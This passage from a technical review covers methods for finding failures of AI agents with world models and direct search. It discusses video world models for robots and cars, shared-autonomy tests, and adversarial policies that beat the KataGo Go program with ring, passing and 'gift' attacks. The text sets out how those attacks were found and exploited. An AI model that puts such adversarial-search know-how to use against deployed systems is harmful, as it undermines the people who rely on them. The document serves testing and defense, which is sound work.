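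In the north, the one-step model produced failures nearly five times as often as the 1,000-step model (2.3% of samples versus 0.5%), but its coverage was 0.20, compared with 0.90. Here again, the sampler that produced failures more often also missed more, apparently because the compression concentrated the model on the most likely failures.

Even a good reference set is incomplete. A type of failure that makes up 0.3% of all failures has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. Some reference failures may also not be worth reproducing. In the south, the diffusion model missed a few rare failures in which the cars moved sideways because of abnormal steering after the collision.

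### A learned simulator that almost never predicted falls

Singh's audit shows what can happen when the training data contain no failures. He studied the Robotic World Model, a network that learns how the four-legged robot ANYmal D moves. The network predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and motor commands, and a second network predicts whether the robot has fallen. Developers can train a walking controller inside this learned simulator instead of a physics program.

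The data released with the model contain 200 seconds of simulated walking, recorded 50 times a second. The robot trots on flat ground throughout and never falls. Singh rebuilt the model, trained single-network versions of it on these data, and trained one controller inside each of three of these versions. He then ran the controllers in a separate physics simulation that he had built by hand. He had checked this simulation by running the original developers' controller in it, and that controller fell in only one of 80 episodes.

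The new controllers fell in all 80 episodes. Inside the learned simulators, at most one of 512 episodes (0.2%) had ended in a fall. A tester who searched for falls there would have found almost none and wrongly concluded that the controllers were safe.

Singh also ran a version of the reproduction test. He gave the learned simulators the true sequence of states leading up to real falls and checked whether they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds. They predicted it in 0% to 12% of cases. He also tried the developers' published version, which was trained on other data, on eight falls from a controller trained inside it, and it missed all eight.

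Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings well, but those recordings contained no falls either. The controllers also moved the robot in ways the training data did not cover. By Singh's measure, the states and commands these controllers produced inside the simulator were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' controller.

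A rebuilt version with five prediction heads made the opposite error, predicting a fall in every episode by about step 17, a third of a second after the start. Its training penalized controllers for entering states where the five predictions disagreed. In the physics simulation, one of the two controllers trained inside it fell every time. The other stood still and never fell, so its predicted falls were false failures.

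More varied data did not solve the problem by itself. Singh trained new five-head simulators on six million steps from his physics simulation, including runs by poor controllers and runs with heavy random noise. The developers' controller almost never fell in the physics simulation, but it fell in 15.5% of episodes in the new simulators, and in 26.6% after they were trained twice as long. Singh attributes part of this gap to two mistakes in his training setup, so broader data may still help.

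An audit of a learned simulator should therefore replay successes as well as failures. A simulator that predicts a fall every time would reproduce every recorded fall and still be useless. Singh's later experiments support using a controller whose behaviour is already known. All 18 of his slightly retrained copies of the published simulator predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced controllers that could walk. Running the developers' controller inside each copy ranked the simulators much better than comparing their eight-step errors did, though this was a secondary analysis.

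All of these results come from one robot and one gait, and Singh tested nothing on a physical robot.

### Failures of the wrong kind

A world model may predict the right number of failures but get wrong how or where they happen. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *WorldFailBench* for seven world models that generate video of robots handling objects. They ran the same agents in each world model and in a reference environment, and people labelled every failure by type and by the stage of the task when it occurred. Their main results come from RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, with five agents, 20 tasks and 50 reference runs for each combination.

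None of the world models predicted success rates closely. The best, DW05, had an average correlation of 0.597 with the agents' success rates in RoboTwin, compared with 0.942 when the researchers ran RoboTwin a second time. DW05 was almost no help in predicting the stage at which agents failed, with a correlation of 0.052, compared with 0.903 for the second RoboTwin run.

The models also confused planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, with execution failures, such as dropping the right one. Their estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, while repeated RoboTwin runs differed by 6 points.

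In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. One agent failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted rates of 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping the small one.

WorldFailBench also includes pairs of nearly identical scenes in which an agent's success rate is much lower in one than in the other. For example, when a bottle was turned from −60° to −80°, one agent's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that it would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs, 400 of the models' 420 predictions understated the size of the change.

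The researchers chose these pairs because the change was large, so a model that is merely imprecise would tend to understate it. But second runs in RoboTwin reproduced the changes almost exactly, so the drops are real. A failure search inside these world models could easily miss these drops. In an audit, the tester should count a failure as reproduced only if it is the right type and occurs at the right stage.

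### Thin data and warning signals

Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate, producing convincing video that departs from what would really happen, mainly where they have little training data. In Hansen and Wang's own training set, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%.

To test whether uneven data caused the errors, the researchers trained the model further, sampling every task equally instead of every frame. Using the new sampling in both parts of the model improved predicted video by 0.88 decibels on average. With the same amount of extra training, using it in only one part improved the video by 0.42 or 0.68 decibels, depending on the part. Uneven data therefore caused at least some of the errors. The study tested only one model size, so it cannot show how much a larger model would have helped, and it used only simulated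 tasks.

They also tested three warning signals that a tester can calculate without knowing the true outcome:

- The round-trip error is the change in a predicted code after the model decodes it into a picture and encodes the picture again.
- Flow instability is how much the model's estimate of the next frame shifts between the later denoising steps.
- Variance between seeds is how much the prediction changes when the model starts from different random noise.

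All three signals tend to rise with the amount of movement in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by that amount. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each adjusted signal correlated at about −0.8 with the quality of the predicted video.

The table shows how well the signals identified two problems with the model: predictions that depend little on the agent's actions, and predictions that are no better than repeating the last frame. A score of 1 means the signal perfectly separates affected tasks from unaffected ones, and 0.5 is chance.

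| Signal | Ignores actions | No better than repeating the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between seeds | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of movement alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

All three signals did better than movement alone for ignored actions, but only about as well for the other problem. One likely reason is that repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a scene where little moves, so the label depends on movement.

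Signals that identify unreliable tasks may not identify the moment when a prediction goes wrong. Singh looked for a signal that would show when the robot simulator's forecast became worse than assuming no further change. His main candidate, which checks whether predicted joint positions agree with predicted joint speeds, scored 0.54, about the same as chance. A wrong prediction can be physically consistent. For example, a robot that stays upright when it should have fallen may look normal. Warning signals can help a tester choose which predictions to rerun in a trusted simulator, but a low reading is not evidence that the model can produce the failures that matter.

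## Widening what the generator can produce

If an audit shows that a generator leaves out failures that matter, the tester can train it on broader data, train it on recorded failures, or steer it toward outcomes it rarely produces. Training can widen the range of outcomes the generator can produce, while steering only finds outcomes already within that range that random sampling would almost never reach. All three methods can also add false failures.

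### Broader training data: the Veo evaluation

General video models learn from footage of far more objects and places than any robotics group could record. A developer can train such a model further on one robot's movements, hoping it can still render everything else.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) did this with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator. Their version predicts what a two-armed robot's four cameras will show, given the current images and the planned arm positions. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

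To create an unfamiliar scene, the researchers took a real image from the overhead camera and wrote a description of the change they wanted. An image editor made the change, and another version of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views. These images became the first frame of an eight-second video, in which the agent chose the robot's movements and the world model predicted the results. People then judged whether the robot had completed its task.

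The researchers checked the predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In familiar conditions, they compared all eight agents on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks. The simulator ranked the agents accurately, and the success rates it predicted correlated strongly with the real ones.

They tested five agents in unfamiliar conditions with four kinds of change: a coloured cloth as the background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object the robot had to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. For the agent that had done best in familiar conditions, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. But with only four points, unrelated numbers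 would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

The researchers also measured ranking errors. For each condition i, they identified every condition j that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to i, and took the largest real difference in success rate, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. These differences averaged 0.06 over all conditions; a perfect ranking would score zero. With four conditions, a single swapped pair whose real success rates differed by 12 percentage points would give that score.

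Predicted and real success rates also correlated strongly across agents under the same change, especially for the cloth and the toys. New objects were less informative because every agent did badly with them, and the videos helped explain why. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best agent reached for a more familiar banana, and similar mistakes accounted for a large share of its failures with new objects.

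This evidence supports using the simulator to compare agents or conditions, but not to estimate how often an agent fails. Predicted success rates were lower than real ones in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so some of the simulated failures were probably false. The model does not simulate contact reliably, particularly with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The four changes also tested new appearances more than new physics, since none involved a liquid.

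### What the safety tests exposed

Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour that would be risky to provoke on a real robot. Another AI model filtered the proposed scenarios, keeping those that contained a hazard, left something ambiguous (such as which object to pick up), and required both the image and the instruction to recognize the danger. The researchers were not looking for plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without running the agent.

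In one scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

The tests therefore found real weaknesses. But the study does not report how many scenarios the researchers tried, how many produced unsafe behaviour in simulation, or how many of those they repeated with props, so a tester cannot tell what share of the simulated hazards would be real.

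### What Waymo has demonstrated

Waymo (2026) applies the same approach to driving. Its world model builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar, the distance measurements its cars make with lasers.

Waymo says the model can simulate situations that its fleet has never observed, even though its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture and a tumbleweed the size of a car. Engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and other road users, or make the car take a different route from the recorded one. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

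Waymo published no accuracy figures with these demonstrations. They show that the model can generate a video of an elephant near the road, but not that the elephant moves as a real one would or that the driving program would respond the same way to a real elephant. The simulated lidar needs particular scrutiny because Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, so the model has to infer an elephant's lidar readings from how it looks on camera. If the model infers them incorrectly, the driving program could fail in the simulation because of a reading that no real elephant would produce.

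An audit using held-back recordings of rare objects could test part of this, but it could not cover events that nobody has recorded with these sensors.

### Adding failures to the training data

Broad data may still contain few failures. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that closes its gripper slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. This motion closely resembles a successful grasp, so a world model trained mainly on successes may predict that the object rises with the gripper.

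To fix this, they also trained the world model on failures. They collected these by adding noise to the robot's controls, moving objects and scripting errors, and by saving the mistakes of partly trained agents. Across three benchmarks of simulated robot tasks, failures made up half of the training runs for LIBERO, 46% for RoboTwin and about 11% for SimplerEnv. In a second stage, they paired each successful segment with the most similar-looking failure from the same task and trained the model to distinguish between the two.

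WorldGuide uses a world model to train agents, not to generate test cases. The model predicts abstract features instead of pictures. The table gives the success rates of agents trained with each version.

| Benchmark | Successes only | Successes and failures | With matched pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, standard scenes | 82.4% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RoboTwin, randomized scenes | 81.9% | 83.5% | 86.1% |
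| LIBERO | 97.5% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 69.6% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX robot | 63.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

Adding failures raised success by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and adding the matched pairs raised it further on every benchmark, by nearly as much or more. These figures measure the agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the world model predicts failures better.

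Even in the model trained on failures, two common scores, similarity to the goal and prediction error, separated failures from successes no better than chance. A score based on the matched pairs ranked a failure as worse than a success about 85% of the time. Failure search therefore needs a score that can recognize failures as well as a generator that can produce them.

### Moving recorded failures into new scenes

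*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses a small number of recorded failures to generate more. The method takes a robot's movements from a failed attempt and inserts them into a recording of a successful one. A world model then generates a video of what those movements would do in the new scene. For example, it used the movements of a robot that dropped a reel of electronic parts outside a bin to generate a video of a different reel falling onto a table.

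For this industrial task, the researchers trained the world model on 66 recordings, 29 of them failures. They combined 27 failures with two successful recordings each and generated two videos per combination, giving 108 candidates. Of these, 75 became failure examples: 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. The researchers labelled each video by what it showed, because the same movements can cause a different failure, or none, in a new scene. Across all their experiments, they discarded about a tenth of the videos as unsuitable.

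They then used the generated videos to train a program that detects failures. On real recordings from a separate session, it detected 33 of 36 failures and raised no false alarms in 41 successful attempts. The best version trained only on real recordings detected 28 failures and raised false alarms in five of the 41. The difference of five detections could be due to chance, but the generated videos also helped in five of six comparisons on other tasks and made no difference in the sixth.

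These results suggest that the videos look enough like real failures to be useful for training a detector. They do not show that each video predicts the right outcome, because nobody ran the transferred movements on a robot in the new scene. The method also depends on recorded failures. It can show a known mistake in new surroundings, but a mistake that no robot in the collection has made will appear only by accident.

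### Why training on successes sometimes produces failures

Generating realistic failures may not always require recorded ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, built a world model called Prophet that generates video from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements. They tuned one version only on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of robot recordings. That version still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it.

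The evidence for this is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often the failures were right. Three agents also practised in the same version of Prophet, and their results give some indirect support. The training method scores each attempt by (R − μ)/σ, where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for a group of attempts. If every attempt in Prophet succeeded, every score would be zero and the agents would learn nothing. After the agents practised in Prophet, their success rates in a separate simulator rose by 6 to 18 percentage points, so Prophet must have produced outcomes that differed in a useful way. However, an automatic judge labelled those outcomes and probably made some mistakes.

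Prophet's failures seem to conflict with the ANYmal D audit, in which simulators trained without falls almost never predicted one. Prophet's earlier training may partly explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on more than 31 million trajectories from several robot collections, which may include missed grasps and other mistakes, and used only successes in the last stage. The ANYmal D simulators learned from a few minutes of steady trotting.

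Breadth cannot be the whole explanation, however. The driving model that Seo and colleagues steered was also built from a general video model, yet it did not generate collisions until they trained it on some. The kind of failure probably matters too. When a robot arm stops short of a cup, the cup stays still. Successful demonstrations contain plenty of arms moving through empty space and objects standing still, so a model can combine the two to generate this failure. A crash or a fall, however, involves motion that successful recordings may never contain.

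How obvious the mistake is in the robot's movements also matters. If the arm heads for the wrong place, the model only has to follow that movement, but if the gripper is a few millimetres off, as in the example from Liu and colleagues, the model has to predict that a nearly correct grasp will fail.

Finally, Prophet's pictures show that some failures are possible, while the audit counted how many real falls the simulators predicted. A model could produce convincing examples and still miss most of a real robot's failures or get their type wrong, as the models in WorldFailBench did.

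None of these studies separates the explanations. A tester could do so by training two copies of a model from the same starting point, one on data that includes failures and one on data that doesn't, then replaying the movements from real failures through both. The replayed failures should include near misses as well as gross errors.

Training data can also teach a model the wrong physics. When people recorded demonstrations for Prophet on the researchers' own robot, they sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through. Prophet then sometimes generated videos in which objects shifted similarly. The researchers regard this as a sign of how faithfully the model learned its data, but it is a defect for a tester, because such a shift could make an attempt succeed that would have failed without a person's help.

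### Steering toward a described failure

A model can generate some failures, but so rarely that a small sample will probably miss them. If one video in 1,000 shows a spill, ten random videos have about a 1% chance of including one. StressDream, Seo and colleagues' method, searches for these failures by keeping the robot's movements fixed and changing the starting noise, which determines everything else in the video.

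The tester describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The world model generates a video. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about video, then judges whether the video matches the description. The score is log p(yes) − log p(no), where p is the probability the vision-language model gives each answer. A 10% probability of "yes" scores −2.2, and a 90% probability scores 2.2.

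The program then calculates how the video would have to change to raise the score, and changes the starting noise in the same direction. This is an approximation, because an exact calculation would have to work backwards through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. The penalties described earlier keep the noise typical of what the model handled in training. The program repeats the cycle 10 times for robot videos and 20 times for driving videos.

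For the robot tests, Seo and colleagues collected 100 failed attempts at tasks that involve a lot of contact. They gave the world model the first images and the movements from each attempt and had people judge whether the generated video showed a failure. Ordinary sampling identified 54% of the failures, and StressDream identified 94%. Ordinary sampling often produced videos of the robot succeeding with movements that had failed in reality.

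The driving experiments used 100 recordings of hazardous events and 200 of imminent collisions. Each description named something that happened shortly after the first frame, so the event being searched for was always possible. According to a separate automatic evaluator, the steered videos matched the descriptions better than the best of several random videos made with the same amount of computation.

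### Whether the steered failures were plausible

The 94% figure doesn't measure false alarms, because all 100 attempts were real failures. A method that always predicted failure would have scored 100%. Seo and colleagues checked for false alarms in other ways, most rigorously with the simulated car described earlier, where StressDream flagged few of the safe cases.

For the robot, they compared similar scenes that differed in how likely a spill was. Steering produced a spill when the robot dropped an open bag of coffee beans, but not when the bag was closed or held sticky candies. These few examples don't establish an error rate.

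They also used the steered videos to improve an agent. They steered each successful demonstration toward failure, then gave those that failed in the video a tenth of the normal weight in training. The agent's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. If the steered failures had been arbitrary, this procedure would have down-weighted good demonstrations at random and would probably not have helped so much.

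Seo and colleagues define a plausible outcome as one that the world model supports, which may not be physically possible. Steering can therefore exploit the world model's errors. It can also raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video. Because the tester has to describe the failure in advance, the method is unlikely to reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

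### Choosing a remedy

Steering is usually the first remedy to try because it does not require retraining the generator. However, each cycle generates a new video, which takes current models several minutes, so 20 cycles could take an hour or more for one case. The result also helps explain why a failure was missing. If steering produces the failure, the generator could already produce it, but ordinary sampling was unlikely to find it. If repeated attempts with different descriptions do not produce it, the problem is probably in the training data.

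The tester then needs to know what the data lack. If an object or a setting is missing, editing scenes with a broadly trained model may be enough, without any recorded failures. Starting from an existing model also reduces the hardware needed. Training Prophet on its broad collection took 64 high-end Nvidia chips, while adapting it to a new dataset took eight.

If the data lack an outcome, such as a crash or a fall, the tester probably needs recorded failures. Steering does not remove this need. Both models that StressDream steered successfully had failures in their training data. FailureGen worked with 29 failures. Collecting that many is feasible for dropped reels but not for serious road accidents, so a trusted simulator may have to supply the accident examples.

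The risk of invented failures is probably highest with steering, because the search favours any error in the model that looks like the requested failure. Movements from recorded failures come from mistakes a robot has made, though the outcome in a new scene is still a prediction. With broad data, the risk grows as scenes differ more from those the developers have checked against reality. With any of these remedies, testers should confirm failures in a trusted simulator or a real trial before counting them.

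Training on failures also uses up recordings needed for an audit. If the tester holds back every recording of at least one type of crash, they can still check whether the generator produces a type it was not trained on.

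## Running a second search without the generator

Retraining or steering a generator still limits the search to what the generator can produce. A direct search skips the generator and varies the simulator's own settings, such as where objects are placed, or the actions that the rules allow another person or player to take. A situation is valid if it breaks none of the explicit rules, even if it resembles no recorded example.

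### A robot arm guided by joystick

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers the person's goal and helps. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, tested a widely used shared autonomy program in simulation. A simulated user steers a robot arm toward one of two or three bottles on a table, and the robot must infer which one.

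With two bottles, nine numbers describe each scenario. Four give the bottles' positions within a 25-by-20-centimetre area that the arm can always reach. The other five shift points on the user's path sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The user steers toward each point in turn and pushes more gently as the arm gets closer to it. The score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, and a run that lasts 10 seconds counts as a failure.

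The search used MAP-Elites, an earlier and simpler quality-diversity algorithm than CMA-ME. It started with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly picked one from the archive and changed its numbers slightly at random. The grid's first feature was the distance between the bottle the user wanted and the nearest other bottle. The second was either the user's total steering error, √(d₁² + … + d₅²), where each d is a sideways shift, or an estimate of how rational the steering looked.

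Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, which searches for a single worst case. The table gives the share of cells filled after 10,000 scenarios, averaged over five runs.

| Features of the grid | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance and steering error, two bottles | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
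| Distance and steering error, three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

These figures count every scenario, including those where the robot did well. The study also reports the sum of the times in all filled cells, and dividing it by the number of filled cells gives a rough average. For two bottles and steering error, the average is 6.4 seconds for random sampling, 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 7.6 for CMA-ES. CMA-ES, which searches for a single worst case, found slower scenarios on average but fewer kinds of them.

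Random sampling almost never tests a user who steers well. If each of the five shifts is equally likely to take any value between −5 and 5 centimetres, a total error below 1 centimetre comes up about once in 19,000 draws. Even 10,000 random scenarios have a 59% chance of including no such user.

The most surprising failure involved this kind of user. One bottle stood closely behind the other, and the user steered almost perfectly toward the far one, but the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Other failures were less surprising, such as the robot reaching the wrong bottle because the steering was noisy.

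Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced both kinds of failure to the same two causes. The program assigns a much lower cost to reaching a bottle once the arm is near it, so the robot overestimates the probability that this bottle is the goal. The simulated user also pushes only weakly near each point on the path, and the robot's own motion cancels the push. When they removed the drop in cost near a bottle, the robot reached the right one in both examples they examined. According to Nikolaidis, they later used the failures to redesign the cost function.

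A real user could free the arm by pushing as hard as possible, but would have to work against the robot. The 10-second timeout therefore depends partly on how the researchers simulated the user. They reproduced some of the scenarios with a real arm and joystick, which shows that these failures can happen but not how often. They suggest testing whether people would cause the failures by placing objects in the same positions and watching how participants steer.

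Explicit rules also don't prevent simulator errors. In another experiment, Fontaine and Nikolaidis put an obstacle in front of the goal and compared two ways of helping the user. Linear blending takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. If the user is going around the obstacle on the left and the robot on the right, the average can point straight at the obstacle, so the arm hit it even with a nearly perfect user. The other method produced only a few collisions. These were false failures caused by delays in the simulator's commands, even though every one of these scenes obeyed the rules.

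Direct search is easiest when a few numbers describe a situation. Nikolaidis notes that the time CMA-ES needs to update its search grows with the square of how many numbers it varies, because it tracks how every pair of them should change together. Going from 32 numbers to 320 makes each update take about 100 times as long. Simplified versions that track fewer of these relationships come close to the same results in many tests. For a camera image with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, writing rules for which combinations of pixels are valid is a harder problem than the update time.

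### Legal but unfamiliar moves in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. The rules define every legal move and determine who has won, so validity is easy to check. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to beat KataGo using only legal moves. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

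The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network but not seeing its internal weights. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

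The adversary first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo did not look ahead. When KataGo passed, it seemed to control most of the board, but a few of the adversary's stones remained inside its territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, the stones stay and KataGo gets no points for that area. Whether this is a real failure therefore depends on which rules the tester adopts.

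Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new one, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move. The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. Against the original KataGo, the attack won 82% of 50 games at a million positions per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

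The adversary loses to amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting a specific weakness. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

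### How later defenses fared

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. The first alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well new attacks worked against each.

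| Defended program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
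| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions instead of 512. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell less, from 65% at 4,096 positions to 27% at 65,536. The two defenses that trained KataGo on attacks worked well against those attacks but not against new variants, even though Tseng and colleagues say a person can easily learn to counter all of the ring attacks.

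The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026, so these win rates may not apply to the current program. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that deliberately messy play can now beat the best Go programs, even with a nine-stone handicap, but this is one player's remark and not a measured win rate.

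A loss by KataGo doesn't always indicate a blind spot. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 match that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won 2–1 with a two-stone head start. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

### Would a generator have missed these attacks?

A generator trained on ordinary games would probably have missed the ring attack. This is an inference, because none of these studies trained such a generator.

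The main support comes from KataGo's developer, who explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare in KataGo's self-play games, so it has too little data to learn them well. A generator trained on the same games would have the same shortage. In an earlier comment, quoted in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, the developer was more than 70% confident that scarce data and the convolutional design together explained the weakness. The vision transformer's losses show that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional design, which makes the training games a more likely cause.

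A search might still steer the generator to a ring even though rings are rare, just as the search in the kitchen study found corridors that random codes seldom produced. The inference is also weaker for the gift attack. The developer notes that similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. A generator might produce the shape easily and still get the order of moves wrong.

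Direct search can miss failures too. The developer expects any one adversary to find one or two variants of the ring, more or less by chance, and then stop exploring others. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after they had blocked the passing trick. A quality-diversity search can look for several weaknesses at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses such a search to find situations that defeat a trained agent. MADRID does not train an adversary, so it needs much less computation than the attacks on KataGo.

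### Errors on and off the manifold

Studies of image classifiers support using both kinds of search. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained generators to approximate the manifold of each class of image and compared two ways of searching for adversarial examples. One changed pixels directly, while the other changed latent codes, which kept every result on the learned manifold.

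Both searches found errors. Most of the images from the pixel search lay off the learned manifold, so a search through the generator would have missed them. The classifiers also made errors on the manifold, including on a set of synthetic letters for which Stutz and colleagues knew the true manifold. Training on these on-manifold errors made the classifiers more accurate on new images, so the researchers regard the errors as ordinary failures to generalize.

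Later work disagrees about whether on-manifold or off-manifold failures matter more. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the usual adversarial examples lie just off the manifold. In their account, training bends a classifier's decision boundary until it runs very close to the real images, so a tiny step off the manifold crosses the boundary. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks along an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it, even against classifiers trained to resist attack.

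An error on an "off-manifold" image may still be a real failure, since the image may be valid, and an "on-manifold" error may be a false one, as when SINVAD's latent search turned a 5 into another digit. Using a separate generator for each class reduces that second risk, but a generator of 5s can still produce an image that looks like a 6.

### When unnatural failures matter

If nobody is trying to make the agent fail, a failure matters only to the extent that the situation causing it is likely to arise. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose not to look for the single worst case, a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, because it is easy to find and unlikely to happen. Similarly, many people had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A tester concerned only with ordinary games could reasonably have given the ring attack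 little weight.

This changes when an opponent wants the agent to fail, because the opponent can create the rare situation on purpose. The risk then depends on how much computing it takes to find the weakness and how easily someone can use it. Finding the ring attack took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and finding the gift attack took 6% of the computing used to train its target. Once an attack is public, other people can use it without repeating the search, as the expert player did.

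A direct search for deliberate attacks should vary only what an attacker could change. A person can step in front of a car or place one bottle behind another, but usually cannot set each pixel of the camera's image. Wang and colleagues criticize another group's attack on KataGo for breaking this rule. The attack added two moves to the board, one of them a bad move that KataGo had supposedly chosen itself, but an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign.

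An unnatural failure can also reveal a defect that causes natural ones. The robot arm's cost function caused failures with both very noisy and nearly perfect users, so investigating either kind could have exposed the problem. This is a reason to investigate a strange failure before dismissing it, but not to count it as an accident that users are likely to have.

### A fair comparison of the two searches

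To find out what the generator makes a search miss, a tester can run both searches on the same agent and compare the valid failures:

1. Use the same simulator, search algorithm, grid and repair rules for both searches, so that only the space being searched differs. Spend equal effort on tuning each one.
2. Give both the same number of simulator runs, and repeat each search several times with different random starts. Report the cost of training the generator separately.
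3. Apply the same failure test to both, and rerun each reported failure to check that it recurs.
4. Mix the failures together and have people judge whether each is valid, without telling them which search it came from. Include some situations already known to be valid or invalid, to check the judges.
5. Decide in advance when two failures count as the same, for example when they have the same cause and fall in the same cell. Then list the valid failures that only the direct search found.
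6. Try to reproduce each failure on that list through the generator by inversion, under the limits the latent search used.

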